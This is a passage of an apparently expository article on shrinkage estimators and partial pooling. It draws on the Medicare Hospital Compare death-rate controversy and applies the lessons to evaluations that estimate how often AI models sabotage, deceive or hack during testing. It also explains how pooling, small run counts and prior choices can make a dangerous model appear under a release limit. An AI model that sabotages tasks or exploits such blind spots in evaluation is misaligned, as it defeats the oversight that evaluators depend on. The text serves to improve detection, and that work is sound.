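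Whether to aim for total or individual accuracy depends on the evaluator's purpose, not on the data. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, compares two people who estimate the same three quantities from the same evidence. The first wants the smallest total error and should shrink the estimates, while the second cares about each quantity for its own sake and doesn't have that reason to shrink them. An evaluator ranking models is in the first person's position, and one looking for a dangerous model is closer to the second's.

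### Treating the models as interchangeable

A common prior makes sense if, before the test, the evaluator has no reason to expect one model's rate to be higher than another's. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*. It has a large effect on the result, because the same record leads to different estimates depending on the group. Three hits in 50 runs give an estimate of 1.6% in a group that averages 0.5%. In a group that averages 3%, with a prior of the same weight, they give 9/250, or 3.6%. The same behavior therefore passes in the first group and fails in the second. Giacomini and colleagues warn that when exchangeability fails, an estimate may reflect who else is in the sample instead of the individual's own quality.

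AI evaluators often have reasons to expect models to differ. A new model may be the first in its group that is skilled enough to carry out an attack. The older models' clean records are then weak evidence of what it will do, but shrinkage still lowers its estimate toward theirs.

The assumption also becomes stronger as the pool gets broader. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) discusses this for clinical trials that estimate a treatment's effect in different subgroups of patients. Pooling across regions assumes only that regions are comparable with one another, while adding sex to the same pool assumes that a difference between regions is comparable with a difference between men and women. An evaluator who pools sabotage, deception and hacking into one analysis makes the same kind of assumption.

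### Too few runs where they matter most

With this prior, a model's observed rate has a weight of *n*/(*n* + 200), where *n* is its number of runs. At 1,000 runs the weight is 0.83, and at ten it is less than 0.05. A model that sabotages three of ten runs has an observed rate of 30%, but its estimated rate is 4/210, or 1.9%, which is under the limit.

Ten runs is a realistic number when tasks are expensive, as in the GAIA example. Expensive tasks are often long ones in which a model works alone with real tools, which also gives it the most opportunity to do serious damage. Cheap question sets, where a model can do little harm, easily supply thousands of data points. Shrinkage is therefore likely to be strongest on some of the tasks where missing a danger would be worst.

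In the Yorkshire simulations, the estimates depended heavily on the amount of data. When the true risk was three times normal, the average estimate was 1.06 times normal in a district with 0.84 expected cases and 2.47 times normal in one with 74.

### Averaging over tasks

An average score can hide a dangerous behavior even without partial pooling across models. Suppose a model sabotages one task out of 1,000 in 30% of its runs and never sabotages the others. Its average sabotage rate is 0.3/1,000, or 0.03%. If the evaluator runs each task once, there is a 70% chance of seeing no sabotage and a 30% chance of observing a rate of 0.1%, which is a twentieth of the release limit. Running that one task ten times would give the evaluator a 97% chance of seeing the sabotage at least once.

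A model that sabotages every task in 0.03% of runs has the same average but poses a different danger. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs repeated runs of the same task and an analysis that lets the rate vary between tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) applies such an analysis to ordinary benchmarks. It describes the spread of success rates across tasks with one or more beta distributions, then uses that spread to predict how often a system would succeed over many more attempts. On 3,600 science questions with five attempts each, this reduced the average error of predictions for 60 attempts from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. But the fitted spread describes the tasks as a group, so the evaluator still has to look at the individual results to find the bad one.

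The problem is larger with real prompts because there are far more possible prompts than anyone can test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that average-case evaluations miss behaviors that are rare under ordinary prompts. It adds that OpenAI's simulation of real use, which estimates how common behaviors will be, loses resolution as those behaviors become rarer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies each prompt's elicitation probability instead of an average. This probability is how often the prompt produces the behavior when the model answers it repeatedly.

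### When shrinkage does no harm

With enough runs, the choice of method hardly matters, and the raw score may even be better. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Tironi and colleagues found that their fitted distributions roughly halved the error in predicting the chance of more successes in a row than they had attempts per problem. When they had enough attempts, the simple estimate was slightly more accurate, with an error of 1.6 points against 1.9 for the fitted distributions.

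Shrinkage is also mild when the fitted spread between models is wide. In AISI's October test, the rates of attempted delivery had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across models. With that spread and 500 runs, Mythos 5's own score would get a weight of 0.99, and partial pooling would lower its 60% rate by only about half a percentage point.

A single outlier can widen the fitted spread. If the evaluator in the 3-in-50 example discarded the old prior and estimated the spread from the current round, the three hits would raise the model's weight from 0.2 to about 0.5 and its estimate to 3.3%. This protection depends on the group being small. Among 200 models that were otherwise alike, one model with three hits would barely affect the fitted spread, and its estimate would be about 1.2%.

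The apparent outlier may also be noise. If all twenty models had a true rate of 0.5%, about one round of testing in 25 would still produce at least one model with three or more hits. In that case, the shrunken estimate of 1.6% would be much closer to the true rate than the raw 6%. Hospital statisticians face the same tradeoff. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* (Woldeyohannes, Cass and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which partial pooling produced fewer false outliers but sometimes shrank estimates too much.

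An evaluator cannot tell from three hits in 50 runs which of these situations applies, but probably can after 50 more runs. A model with a hit rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of producing no hits in those extra runs, while a model with a rate of 6% has less than a 5% chance.

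## What happened when Medicare shrank hospital death rates

In 2007 Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, began publishing individual hospitals' death rates for heart-attack patients on its Hospital Compare website. The statistical model behind these figures moved small hospitals' rates almost all the way to the national average. This hid the fact that small hospitals were, on average, considerably more dangerous for heart-attack patients than large ones. Medicare's records cover so many patients that researchers could check the shrunken estimates against actual deaths, which makes this the best-documented case of shrinkage hiding poor performance.

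*When Public Reporting Misleads the Public* (Silber, 2019) explains how Medicare arrived at the model, which Silber has criticized since 2010. Medicare had stopped publishing an earlier set of death rates by 1997, after a researcher showed that its model underestimated the risk of the sickest patients and overestimated that of the healthiest. The replacement also had to work for hospitals with few patients. In a study from the late 1980s, hospitals' heart-attack death rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and varied far more among hospitals with few patients, since a hospital whose only patient dies has a death rate of 100%. The researchers in that study ranked hospitals by statistical significance instead, but a small hospital almost never has enough patients for a significant result, so small hospitals looked average. Partial pooling could give even a small hospital a stable estimate.

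### How much a hospital's own record counted

The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0230* defines the outcome as death from any cause within 30 days of admission, among patients aged 65 or older. Hospital Compare's model describes a patient's chance of dying in log-odds:

log-odds of death = hospital effect + patient's risk factors.

The risk factors include age and earlier heart attacks. The model treats the hospital effects as draws from a single bell curve, with one mean and one spread for the whole country. Statisticians call this a *random-effects model*. The model uses no information about the hospitals themselves, such as how many heart attack patients they treat or whether they can perform heart surgery.

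To get the published figure, Medicare divided a predicted death rate, *P*, by an expected one, *E*, and multiplied the result by the national rate. *E* is the rate the model would expect if the same patients had gone to a typical hospital. *P* is the hospital's own rate after shrinkage, which Silber describes as approximately

*P* = *w* × observed death rate + (1 − *w*) × *E*.

He calculated from the data that *w* was about 0.05 for the smallest fifth of hospitals and generally below 0.5 even for very large ones.

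Suppose 30% of a small hospital's patients die and the model's expected rate is 15%. Then *P* is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 15%, or 15.75%. If the national rate is 15%, the site would report a death rate of about 15.8%, even though the hospital had twice the expected number of deaths.

### Checking the small hospitals as a group

A few extra deaths at one small hospital can't show that this estimate is wrong, because they may be bad luck. But Medicare had data on many small hospitals, and there was already good reason to expect them to do worse as a group. *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions* (Ross, Normand and colleagues, 2010) studied 734,972 heart-attack hospitalizations and found lower death rates at hospitals that treated more patients. Its coauthors included Harlan Krumholz, who had led the development of Hospital Compare's model.

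Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested the Hospital Compare model on 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They compared its average death rates with those from an ordinary regression, which adjusts for patients' risk factors without shrinking hospitals' rates toward the average. The Hospital Compare model significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals. According to Silber's later account, it made small and large hospitals look alike, although the actual risk of death was 50% higher at the smallest fifth of hospitals than at the largest fifth. Adding each hospital's number of Medicare heart-attack patients to the model significantly improved its predictions.

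A model can fit the data used to build it and still predict badly, so George, Ročková, Rosenbaum, Silber and colleagues tested predictions on new patients in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2017). They had two and a half years of data on 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals. They fitted several models to the first two years and kept the last six months for the test.

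In those six months, 1,302 patients went to the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals, which had each treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years. These patients were 84 years old on average, compared with 78 at the highest-volume fifth, and they were sicker. A direct comparison would therefore have made the low-volume hospitals look worse because of their patients' condition. George and colleagues matched each of the 1,302 patients with five similar patients at high-volume hospitals, then used each model to predict how many in each group would die.

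| | Low-volume hospitals | High-volume hospitals, matched patients |
|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Hospital Compare model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Model with volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% |
| Model with volume, staffing and other predictors | 29.6% | 21.0% |

The Hospital Compare model predicted about 301 deaths among the 1,302 patients, and 369 died. It predicted a death rate above the national average of 15% only because these patients were old and sick. It attributed almost none of the risk to the hospitals, so it predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points between the matched groups when the actual gap was 8.5.

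Small hospitals may have had sicker patients in ways that Medicare's records don't show, and matching can't correct for that, as George and colleagues acknowledge. This limits what the comparison can prove about the quality of care, but the model still failed to predict how many patients would die.

This kind of test is called *out-of-sample calibration*. An evaluator groups units by a characteristic that might matter, adds up the shrunken estimates in each group, and compares each total with the actual outcomes in new data. The group totals can reveal errors that are undetectable in any single unit.

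### Shrinking toward similar hospitals

George and colleagues kept the shrinkage but changed where it led. In their models, a hospital's estimate moves toward the average for hospitals like it, which statisticians call a *shrinkage target*. The simplest version replaces the single national mean of the hospital effects with a line:

mean hospital effect = *a* − 0.106 × ln(volume + 1),

where *a* is a constant. The slope of −0.106 comes from the data, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. If volume made no difference, the fitted slope would have been near zero and the model would have reduced to Medicare's. With this slope, the average hospital with 10 patients has odds of death about 1.6 times those of the average hospital with 1,000. A patient with a 15% risk at the larger hospital would have a risk of about 22% at the smaller one.

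The fullest model let the effect of volume follow a curve and added the numbers of nurses and trainee doctors per bed, the hospital's ability to perform certain heart procedures, and an interaction between volume and the patient's age. More nurses and trainees per bed were associated with lower mortality. The ability to perform the heart procedures had no clear separate effect, probably because large hospitals are much more likely to offer them. Volume was the most important addition. The model with only a straight-line volume effect achieved almost three-quarters of the fullest model's improvement in fit to the new patients, measured by log-likelihood, and came closest to the observed death rate at small hospitals.

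The new targets changed the classification of many hospitals. George and colleagues classed a hospital as high-mortality if its entire 95% interval was above the national average. Thirty of 4,396 hospitals met that standard under the Hospital Compare model, compared with 1,028 under the fullest model. Those 1,028 included 906 of the 1,116 hospitals in the lowest-volume quarter, all of which the Hospital Compare model had classed as average.

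Most of these 906 hospitals had too few patients to be classed as high-mortality on their own records. They were classed that way largely because similar hospitals had high death rates, so the count is not evidence of 906 bad hospitals. Among the quarter of hospitals with the most patients, the number classed as high-mortality fell from 20 to 4, probably because the new model pulls estimates for large hospitals toward their group's low average, which can make a bad hospital look better than it should. A shrinkage target corrects the average for each kind of hospital, but the estimates can still hide a hospital that is exceptional for its kind.

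### How many star ratings changed

Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, measured how the choice of shrinkage target would change one-to-five-star ratings like those Medicare publishes for hospitals' overall quality. They used deaths among 115,084 patients who had aortic valve replacement at 1,166 hospitals. Many low-volume hospitals perform this heart operation, and survival is strongly related to volume. The researchers rated every hospital twice, once with shrinkage toward a common mean and once with shrinkage toward a target based on the hospital's volume.

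The table compares actual deaths with the standard method's estimates. A ratio of 1 means there were as many deaths as expected for the patients treated. The last column shows how often the two sets of star ratings disagreed.

| Cases per hospital | Actual deaths / expected deaths | Median ratio after standard shrinkage | Star ratings that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 | 29.1% |
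| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 8.5% |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 10.4% |

With volume-based targets, the median ratios no longer differed significantly from the actual ones. Under the standard method, 93 hospitals with fewer than 25 cases had three stars. With volume-based targets, 56 of them fell to one or two stars. No larger three-star hospital fell, and 131 three-star hospitals of all sizes rose to four.

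Glance and colleagues conclude that the standard method does not distort star ratings for hospitals with more than 25 cases, the minimum Medicare uses for public reporting. This counts in Medicare's favor, since the worst distortion affected hospitals whose results it did not publish. But in these data the minimum would leave out a quarter of the hospitals, and as a group those hospitals had the worst results.

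The conclusion also concerns star ratings, which depend on how a hospital compares with others. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 37% more deaths than expected, but the standard method typically estimated that they had slightly fewer than expected. Most got the same star rating under both methods, but a patient who relied on the estimated death rate would have been badly misled.

### The case for Medicare's method

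In 2011 Medicare asked a committee of statisticians to respond to complaints about the model, including that it hid the performance of small hospitals. The committee defended shrinkage in its report, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012). It argued that small hospitals' raw rates are too unstable to reveal much about the quality of care, and that publishing them would mean praising and blaming hospitals for chance results. If true differences between hospitals are small, a good method should remove most of the variation in the raw rates. But the committee also made it a top priority for Medicare to evaluate shrinkage targets based on hospital characteristics.

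It was more cautious about volume. Low volume may be a sign that the model has failed to account for how sick a hospital's patients are, and adjusting for volume would then penalize the hospital for having sicker patients. Ash and colleagues recommend trying other characteristics first and, if Medicare does use volume, taking it from an earlier period. George and colleagues partly answer this concern with a separate analysis, which used the number of beds each hospital had in 2008, before any of the deaths they studied, and still found higher mortality at smaller hospitals.

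Adjusting *E*, the expected death rate, for volume could also hold small hospitals to a lower standard, because Medicare would be comparing them with other small hospitals. The group with 1.90 times the expected deaths would then have a ratio near 1, which would hide its excess deaths again. Ash and colleagues agree with Silber that *E* should depend only on the patients. Volume belongs in the target for *P*, where it changes the estimate of a hospital's performance without changing the standard.

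The hardest objection to answer is that a volume-based target gives an excellent small hospital too high an estimated death rate because its peers do poorly, and the hospital has too few patients to prove otherwise. Silber replies that estimates based on similar hospitals are more accurate on average, and that Medicare's method reports every small hospital as average, however good or bad it is. He suggests telling patients that a hospital is too small for a stable estimate and that similar hospitals have done poorly. Glance and colleagues accept that some good hospitals would be misclassified and leave policymakers to decide whether warning patients justifies those errors.

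Part of the dispute comes from using one number for two purposes. Ash and colleagues distinguish *profiling*, which measures how a hospital did with its own patients compared with a national standard, from helping a patient choose a hospital. Their committee considered only profiling. They note that Medicare warned against comparing hospitals with these figures, and they call the name Hospital Compare "unfortunate."

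### When the amount of data is related to the danger

The same error can occur in any group of tested units, including AI models. Take all the units that have the same number of runs, and therefore the same weight *w*. On average, their shrunken estimates are off by

(1 − *w*) × (group mean − true mean of these units).

If units with few runs are no more dangerous than the rest, the second factor is zero and the individual errors cancel out. If they are more dangerous, the second factor is negative, and the first factor is largest for the units with the fewest runs. Shrinkage then makes the most dangerous units look safer than they are, and testing more units of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

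Such a relationship could easily arise with AI models. The most capable models may get the fewest runs because their tasks are long and expensive, and an evaluator who stops a test after a serious incident will have only a few runs from the model that caused it. Suppose ten highly capable models get 50 runs each and have true rates that average 2%. With the prior from the 3-in-50 example, *w* is 0.2 and the group mean is 0.5%, so the average error is 0.8 × (0.5% − 2%), or −1.2 percentage points. The ten estimates will average about 0.8%, which implies four hits in the next 500 runs, but the models will produce about ten. An evaluator who compares these two counts can discover the problem even if no single model's record looks alarming. If evaluators instead give the most runs to the models they already distrust, the bias reverses, and shrinkage mainly overstates the rates of safe models with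 little testing.

The comparison with hospitals is weakest when it comes to collecting more data, because a small hospital can't arrange to have more heart-attack patients. An evaluator who doubts an estimate based on 50 runs can usually order 50 more. Even at several hundred dollars a run, a company about to release a major model can afford that. Evaluators can also give every model the same tasks, so they don't have to correct for one model getting harder cases than another.

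But when evaluators can't do more runs, they have less data than Medicare did. Among 23 heart-attack patients with a 15% risk of death, three or four will die on average, while 50 runs with a hit rate of 0.5% produce an average of 0.25 hits. Medicare also had data on hundreds of small hospitals from which to estimate a separate target. An evaluator with two or three models of a new and more capable kind has to choose the target largely by judgment, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose the evaluator raises the target from 0.5% to 2%, with a prior that still counts as 200 runs. A model with no hits in 50 runs then gets an estimate of 4/250, or 1.6%, which is the same estimate that the model with three hits got under the original prior.

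## Estimators that shrink ordinary cases and spare exceptional ones

Statisticians protect a member that is exceptional even for its kind by changing the amount of shrinkage instead of the target. They still pull ordinary members toward the mean, but limit or remove the pull on members far from it.

Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, asks readers to imagine that the 18 baseball players are 18 experimental drugs and that their batting averages are cure rates for a terrible disease. Few people would be happy to cut the best drug's estimate from .400 to .294 to reduce the group's total error. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) adds that the James-Stein guarantee of a lower total depends on counting every member's error equally. The guarantee no longer holds if some errors count for much more than others, as they do for an evaluator looking for one dangerous model.

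### A cap on how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris proposed a simple compromise in articles from 1971 and 1972, before they published the baseball analysis. Their *limited-translation* rule shrinks every score as usual but never moves it by more than a fixed number of standard errors, *D*. For a score above the group mean,

estimate = the larger of (shrunk estimate) and (raw score − *D* × standard error).

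For scores below the mean, the rule takes the smaller of the shrunk estimate and the raw score plus *D* standard errors. The raw scores stay unchanged when *D* = 0, and a very large *D* gives ordinary shrinkage.

The table shows how caps of different sizes changed the baseball estimates. The first column gives the share of the expected improvement over raw scores that each version keeps. The errors are in units of about one standard error.

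| Share of expected gain kept | Estimate for Clemente (actual: .346) | Total squared error | Largest single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (raw scores) | .400 | 17.56 | 2.17 |
| 80% | .351 | 5.83 | 1.49 |
| 90% | .334 | 4.49 | 1.25 |
| 100% (James-Stein) | .290 | 5.01 | 1.08 |

The 80% version caps the movement at 0.68 standard errors. In theory, this lowers the largest expected squared error that any one player can have from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of a raw average. The largest actual error increased, however, because the cap also limits the movement of scores that are extreme by chance. That error was Munson's in every version, and his poor start to the season was due to bad luck, not low ability.

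The cap costs little on average because few members of an ordinary group are far enough from the mean for it to matter. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, derive the cost exactly for groups whose true values follow a bell curve with a known spread. Suppose the cap takes effect once a raw score is *c* standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation is that of the raw scores. For a single measured quantity, their formula for the lost share of the gain reduces to

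share lost = 2 × [(1 + *c*²) × *Q*(*c*) − *c* × *φ*(*c*)],

where *Q*(*c*) is the probability that a standard bell curve exceeds *c*, and *φ*(*c*) is the height of the curve at *c*. The loss is 15% for *c* = 1, about 5% for *c* = 1.5 and about 1% for *c* = 2. In return, the expected squared error for a distant member levels off. Under ordinary shrinkage it keeps growing with the square of the distance.

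In the 3-in-50 example, an evaluator must choose which standard error to use. At the group's average rate of 0.5%, the standard error for 50 runs is 1.0 percentage point. Capping the shrinkage at one standard error raises the estimate for three hits from 1.6% to 5%, but it also raises the estimate for two hits to 3%, over the 2% limit. In a group of twenty, some harmless model often gets two hits by luck, and the evaluator would hold it back. A cap of 2.5 standard errors gives 3.5% for three hits and 1.5% for two, so only three hits exceeds the limit. If the evaluator instead calculates the standard error from the model's own rate of 6%, it is 3.4 points, and a cap of one standard error gives 2.6% for three hits. The theory doesn't settle this choice because it assumes that every member has the same known standard error.

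### How the tail of the prior sets the pull

A cap is an addition to the statistical model. Heavy-tailed priors produce similar behavior from within it. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, start from a formula that shows why. When chance errors follow a bell curve, the posterior mean is

estimate = raw score + sampling variance × slope of ln *f* at the raw score.

Here *f* is the distribution of raw scores that the prior leads one to expect, with chance error included. Above the mean, *f* falls as scores get higher, so the slope is negative and the estimate moves down. How far it moves depends on how steeply the logarithm of *f* falls at that point:

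- With a normal prior, ln *f* is a parabola. Its slope grows in proportion to the distance from the mean, and so does the pull.
- A double-exponential prior falls by the same factor with every further step from the center. Far from the mean, ln *f* is nearly a straight line, so the pull approaches a maximum and stays there.
- A Cauchy prior falls only with the square of the distance. Its logarithm flattens out, and the pull fades toward zero.

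Pericchi and Pérez fitted all three priors to the baseball data with the same quartiles, so the priors differ mainly in their tails. A score ten standard errors above the mean would move down by 7.9 standard errors under the normal prior, 2.0 under the double-exponential prior and about 0.2 under the Cauchy prior. Near the mean, all three shrink scores by similar amounts, though the heavy-tailed priors shrink them slightly more.

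A *horseshoe* prior combines heavy tails with a very tall, narrow peak at the center. It shrinks small deviations almost to zero and barely changes large ones. Pericchi and Pérez used a prior with the same two features that has an explicit formula. The table compares forecasts for the rest of the season against the original James-Stein estimates.

| Method | Estimate for Clemente (actual: .346) | Mean squared error relative to James-Stein |
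|---|---|---|
| Raw average | .400 | 350% |
| Group mean for everyone | .265 | 113% |
| Normal prior (James-Stein) | .290 | 100% |
| Double-exponential prior | .304 | 99% |
| Cauchy prior | .314 | 95% |
| Horseshoe-type prior | .291 | 93% |

Pericchi and Pérez conclude that heavy-tailed priors both shrink extreme players less and reduce the total error. In the table, these two benefits are largest under different priors. The horseshoe-type prior had the lowest error but barely changed the estimate for Clemente. It improved most on Munson and Johnstone, whose early averages were misleading, by moving their estimates *closer* to the group mean. The Cauchy prior helped Clemente's estimate most and reduced the total error by 5%. A version of it that also put a heavy-tailed prior on the spread of abilities came nearest to achieving both benefits, with an estimate of .309 for Clemente and an error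 of 93%. These differences are small and come from one set of 18 players, chosen to include an exceptional one.

The prediction intervals are better evidence for heavy-tailed priors. The 80% intervals from the three Cauchy-based priors included Clemente's .346, while those from the normal prior did not. For an alarm, an interval that includes the true value may matter more than a small reduction in average error.

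These results also depend on bell-shaped errors. In *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data*, Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2019) warn that known results about horseshoe-type priors do not carry over directly to counts. They derive conditions under which the posterior mean does not shrink a very large count, and propose priors that meet those conditions exactly or approximately. Their priors are for counts with no upper limit. For hits in a fixed number of runs, there is a simpler way to allow for the possibility that a model is dangerous.

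### A prior with a dangerous group

A *mixture prior* treats the models as coming from two groups. Suppose the evaluator in the 3-in-50 example believes 95% of models are ordinary, with rates that follow the earlier Beta(1, 199), and 5% are dangerous, with rates that follow Beta(1, 9). Rates in the dangerous group average 10% and vary widely.

A model's record now does two things. It updates the model's rate within each group, and it changes the probability that the model belongs to each group. For a Beta(1, *b*) group, the probability of three hits in 50 runs is proportional to

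6*b* / [(*b* + 47)(*b* + 48)(*b* + 49)(*b* + 50)].

This is 15.5 times as large for *b* = 9 as for *b* = 199. The prior odds of belonging to the dangerous group are 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 15.5 gives posterior odds of 0.82, which is a probability of 45%. If the model is ordinary, its estimated rate is 4/250, or 1.6%, as before. If it is dangerous, the estimate is 4/60, or 6.7%. The posterior mean weights the two:

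0.55 × 1.6% + 0.45 × 6.7% = 3.9%.

The model's estimated rate is now well over the 2% limit, and the probability that its true rate exceeds 2% rises from 26.5% to 58%. The next table shows the effect on other 50-run records.

| Hits | Observed rate | Estimate, single prior | Estimate, mixture prior | Probability of dangerous group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4% |
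| 2 | 4% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 16% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 45% |
| 4 | 8% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 78% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 94% |

The estimator applies nearly all of the usual shrinkage to models with zero or one hit and almost none to a model with five. False alarms are tolerable because a group of twenty harmless models rarely includes one with three hits.

The 5% is an assumption, and the estimates for suspicious records change a good deal with it:

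| Assumed share of dangerous models | Estimate after 0 hits | Estimate after 2 hits | Estimate after 3 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 5.6% |

The decision is less sensitive to the assumed share than the estimate is. A model with three hits fails whenever the assumed share is above about 0.55%, or one model in 180. A model with two hits fails only when the share is above about 7%. An evaluator who thinks the true share is between those figures can decide about either model without settling on an exact number.

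The estimate also depends on the rates assumed for the dangerous group. If they are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the group's assumed share is 5%, the estimate for the model with three hits is 2.5%. An evaluator who expects only blatant saboteurs might instead use Beta(10, 10), which is centered on 50%. Three hits in 50 runs would be very unlikely for such a model, so the probability that it belongs to the dangerous group falls to 0.03% and the estimate returns to 1.6%. This prior would not help the evaluator detect a model that misbehaves in 6% of its runs.

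Mixture priors and caps are closely related. Koenker and Gu build on a 1952 result by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who looked for the estimator with the smallest average error under a trusted prior, subject to a ceiling on its expected error for any single true value. They showed that this is the same problem as preparing for a prior in which a share ε of the members comes from the worst possible other distribution, with a lower ceiling corresponding to a larger ε. With a normal prior, a slightly relaxed version of the problem gives the limited-translation rule.

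Koenker and Gu also measured how much this protection against outliers increases error when there are none. In simulated groups of 1,000 members, where real differences and chance error were equally large, the raw scores had a mean squared error of 1.00 and the best possible estimator had 0.50. Preparing for 5% outliers raised the error only to 0.53, while preparing for 10% raised it to 0.55 and 40% to 0.68.

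All of these methods treat an extreme score as a sign of an exceptional member. But Koenker and Gu show that if the *noise* has heavy tails, extreme scores are more likely to be bad measurements, and the best estimator shrinks them harder. In a dangerous-behavior evaluation, such noise could come from a grader that misreads one model's style and flags several harmless runs, or from one odd task setup repeated across runs. Before an evaluator leaves a score based on three hits unshrunk, someone should read the three transcripts.

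### One set of estimates for three purposes

Statisticians have also tried to correct the spread of the whole list of posterior means, which is too narrow. *Constrained Bayes* estimates stretch the list until its spread is right. As Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, describes them, they minimize squared error subject to conditions on the mean and spread of the whole group. In practice, each estimate's distance from the average posterior mean gets multiplied by

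√(1 + average posterior variance / variance of the posterior means).

In the 3-in-50 example, suppose the other two hits came from two different models. With the original Beta(1, 199) prior, the average posterior variance is 0.198 and the variance of the twenty posterior means is 0.082, both in squared percentage points, so the multiplier is 1.85. The estimate for the model with three hits is 1.1 points above the average of 0.5%, so it becomes 0.5% + 1.85 × 1.1%, or 2.5%, which is over the limit. But constrained Bayes multiplies every estimate's distance from the average by the same factor, whether the model is ordinary or exceptional, and it sacrifices some accuracy for individual models to get the spread right.

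Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, wanted estimates that would give good ranks, a good picture of the group's distribution and good individual values. Their method has three steps:

1. Average the models' posteriors to estimate how the true rates are distributed across the group.
2. Rank the models by their expected rank under the posterior.
3. Hand out evenly spaced percentiles of the distribution from step 1 in the order from step 2. With twenty models, the highest-ranked gets the 97.5th percentile, the next gets the 92.5th, and so on.

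Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) acknowledge in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* that no single set of estimates can be the best for all three purposes. They argue that reporting one set that does well on each makes results more credible and easier to communicate. The ranking step matters only when models have different amounts of data. Lin, Louis and colleagues cite a result by Shen and Louis that nearly all sensible ranking methods agree when the posteriors are clearly ordered, as they are for twenty models with 50 runs each.

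For the model with three hits, the triple-goal estimate under the original prior is 1.95%, which is higher than the posterior mean but still low enough to pass. The 97.5th percentile is calculated from posteriors that already include the prior's assumption that high rates almost never occur, and assigning percentiles to models does not remove that assumption. Under the mixture prior with a 5% share, the triple-goal estimate is 3.1% and the model fails. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* lists this heavy reliance on the prior among the method's limitations.

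An evaluator can also report the probability that a model belongs to each group, instead of a single all-purpose number. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that each of about 100 US job-training centers belongs to the lower, middle or upper tier, to inform decisions about contracts and oversight. A similar statement about a model would be "a 45% chance of belonging to the dangerous group", which is harder to mistake for a clean result than 1.95%.

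### How little twenty models reveal about the tail

Estimating the share of dangerous models from the data doesn't remove the need for an assumption when there are only twenty models. The twenty records in the example are most probable if the share is about 0.2%. At that share, the estimate for the model with three hits is 1.7%, so the model passes. But the records are almost exactly as probable if there is no dangerous group at all, 84% as probable at a share of 5%, and 18% as probable at a share of 20%, where the estimate is 5.6%. The data are therefore compatible with estimates on both sides of the limit, and an evaluator who automatically uses the best-fitting share gets the one below it.

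Knowing each model's group for certain would not help much. If 5% of all models were dangerous, a sample of twenty would contain none of them 36% of the time. Koenker and Gu found that even 100 members were too few to estimate the whole prior from the data without assuming its shape. The resulting estimates were too variable, although with 500 or 1,000 members they came close to the best possible. (Analysts of drug-safety reports can fit such flexible priors because they have far more cases.)

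Standard tools for choosing between statistical models do not solve the problem either. Pericchi and Pérez applied two common measures of predictive accuracy to their baseball models, and the normal prior scored slightly better than the heavy-tailed ones on both. On one, where lower is better, the normal prior scored 52.1 and the Cauchy prior 52.5, with standard errors of more than 3. Seventeen of the 18 players provide almost no information about how often someone like Clemente appears.

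The evaluator therefore chooses the tail, even if only by accepting a software default. Efron worries that modern computing has encouraged statisticians to choose distributions for mathematical convenience at the level where the data provide the least guidance. A single beta distribution is one such choice. Using it means assuming, without having to say so, that there is no separate dangerous group. An evaluator who uses a mixture has to state the dangerous group's share, which colleagues can dispute, and should do so before seeing the results. Publishing the estimate for several shares, as in the table above, shows readers whether the decision depends on the share chosen.

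More runs reduce that dependence. Suppose the model with three hits gets another 50 runs. If all 50 are clean, its estimate is between 1.4% and 1.9% for any assumed share from 1% to 10%, and the model passes. If it has three more hits, the estimate is between 3.9% and 5.8% for the same shares, and the model fails.

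## Testing whether a model or a transcript is an outlier

When a model has three hits in 50 runs, any estimate of its rate depends on assumptions about dangerous models, and twenty models are too few to check those assumptions. An evaluator can instead test whether the model's record fits the rest of the group. The evaluator assumes that the model is ordinary (the *null hypothesis*) and calculates the probability of a record at least this bad under that assumption. If that probability, the *p-value*, is very small, the model deserves investigation. The evaluator needs to describe only ordinary models, without guessing how common dangerous models are or how often they misbehave.

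### Extremes and outliers

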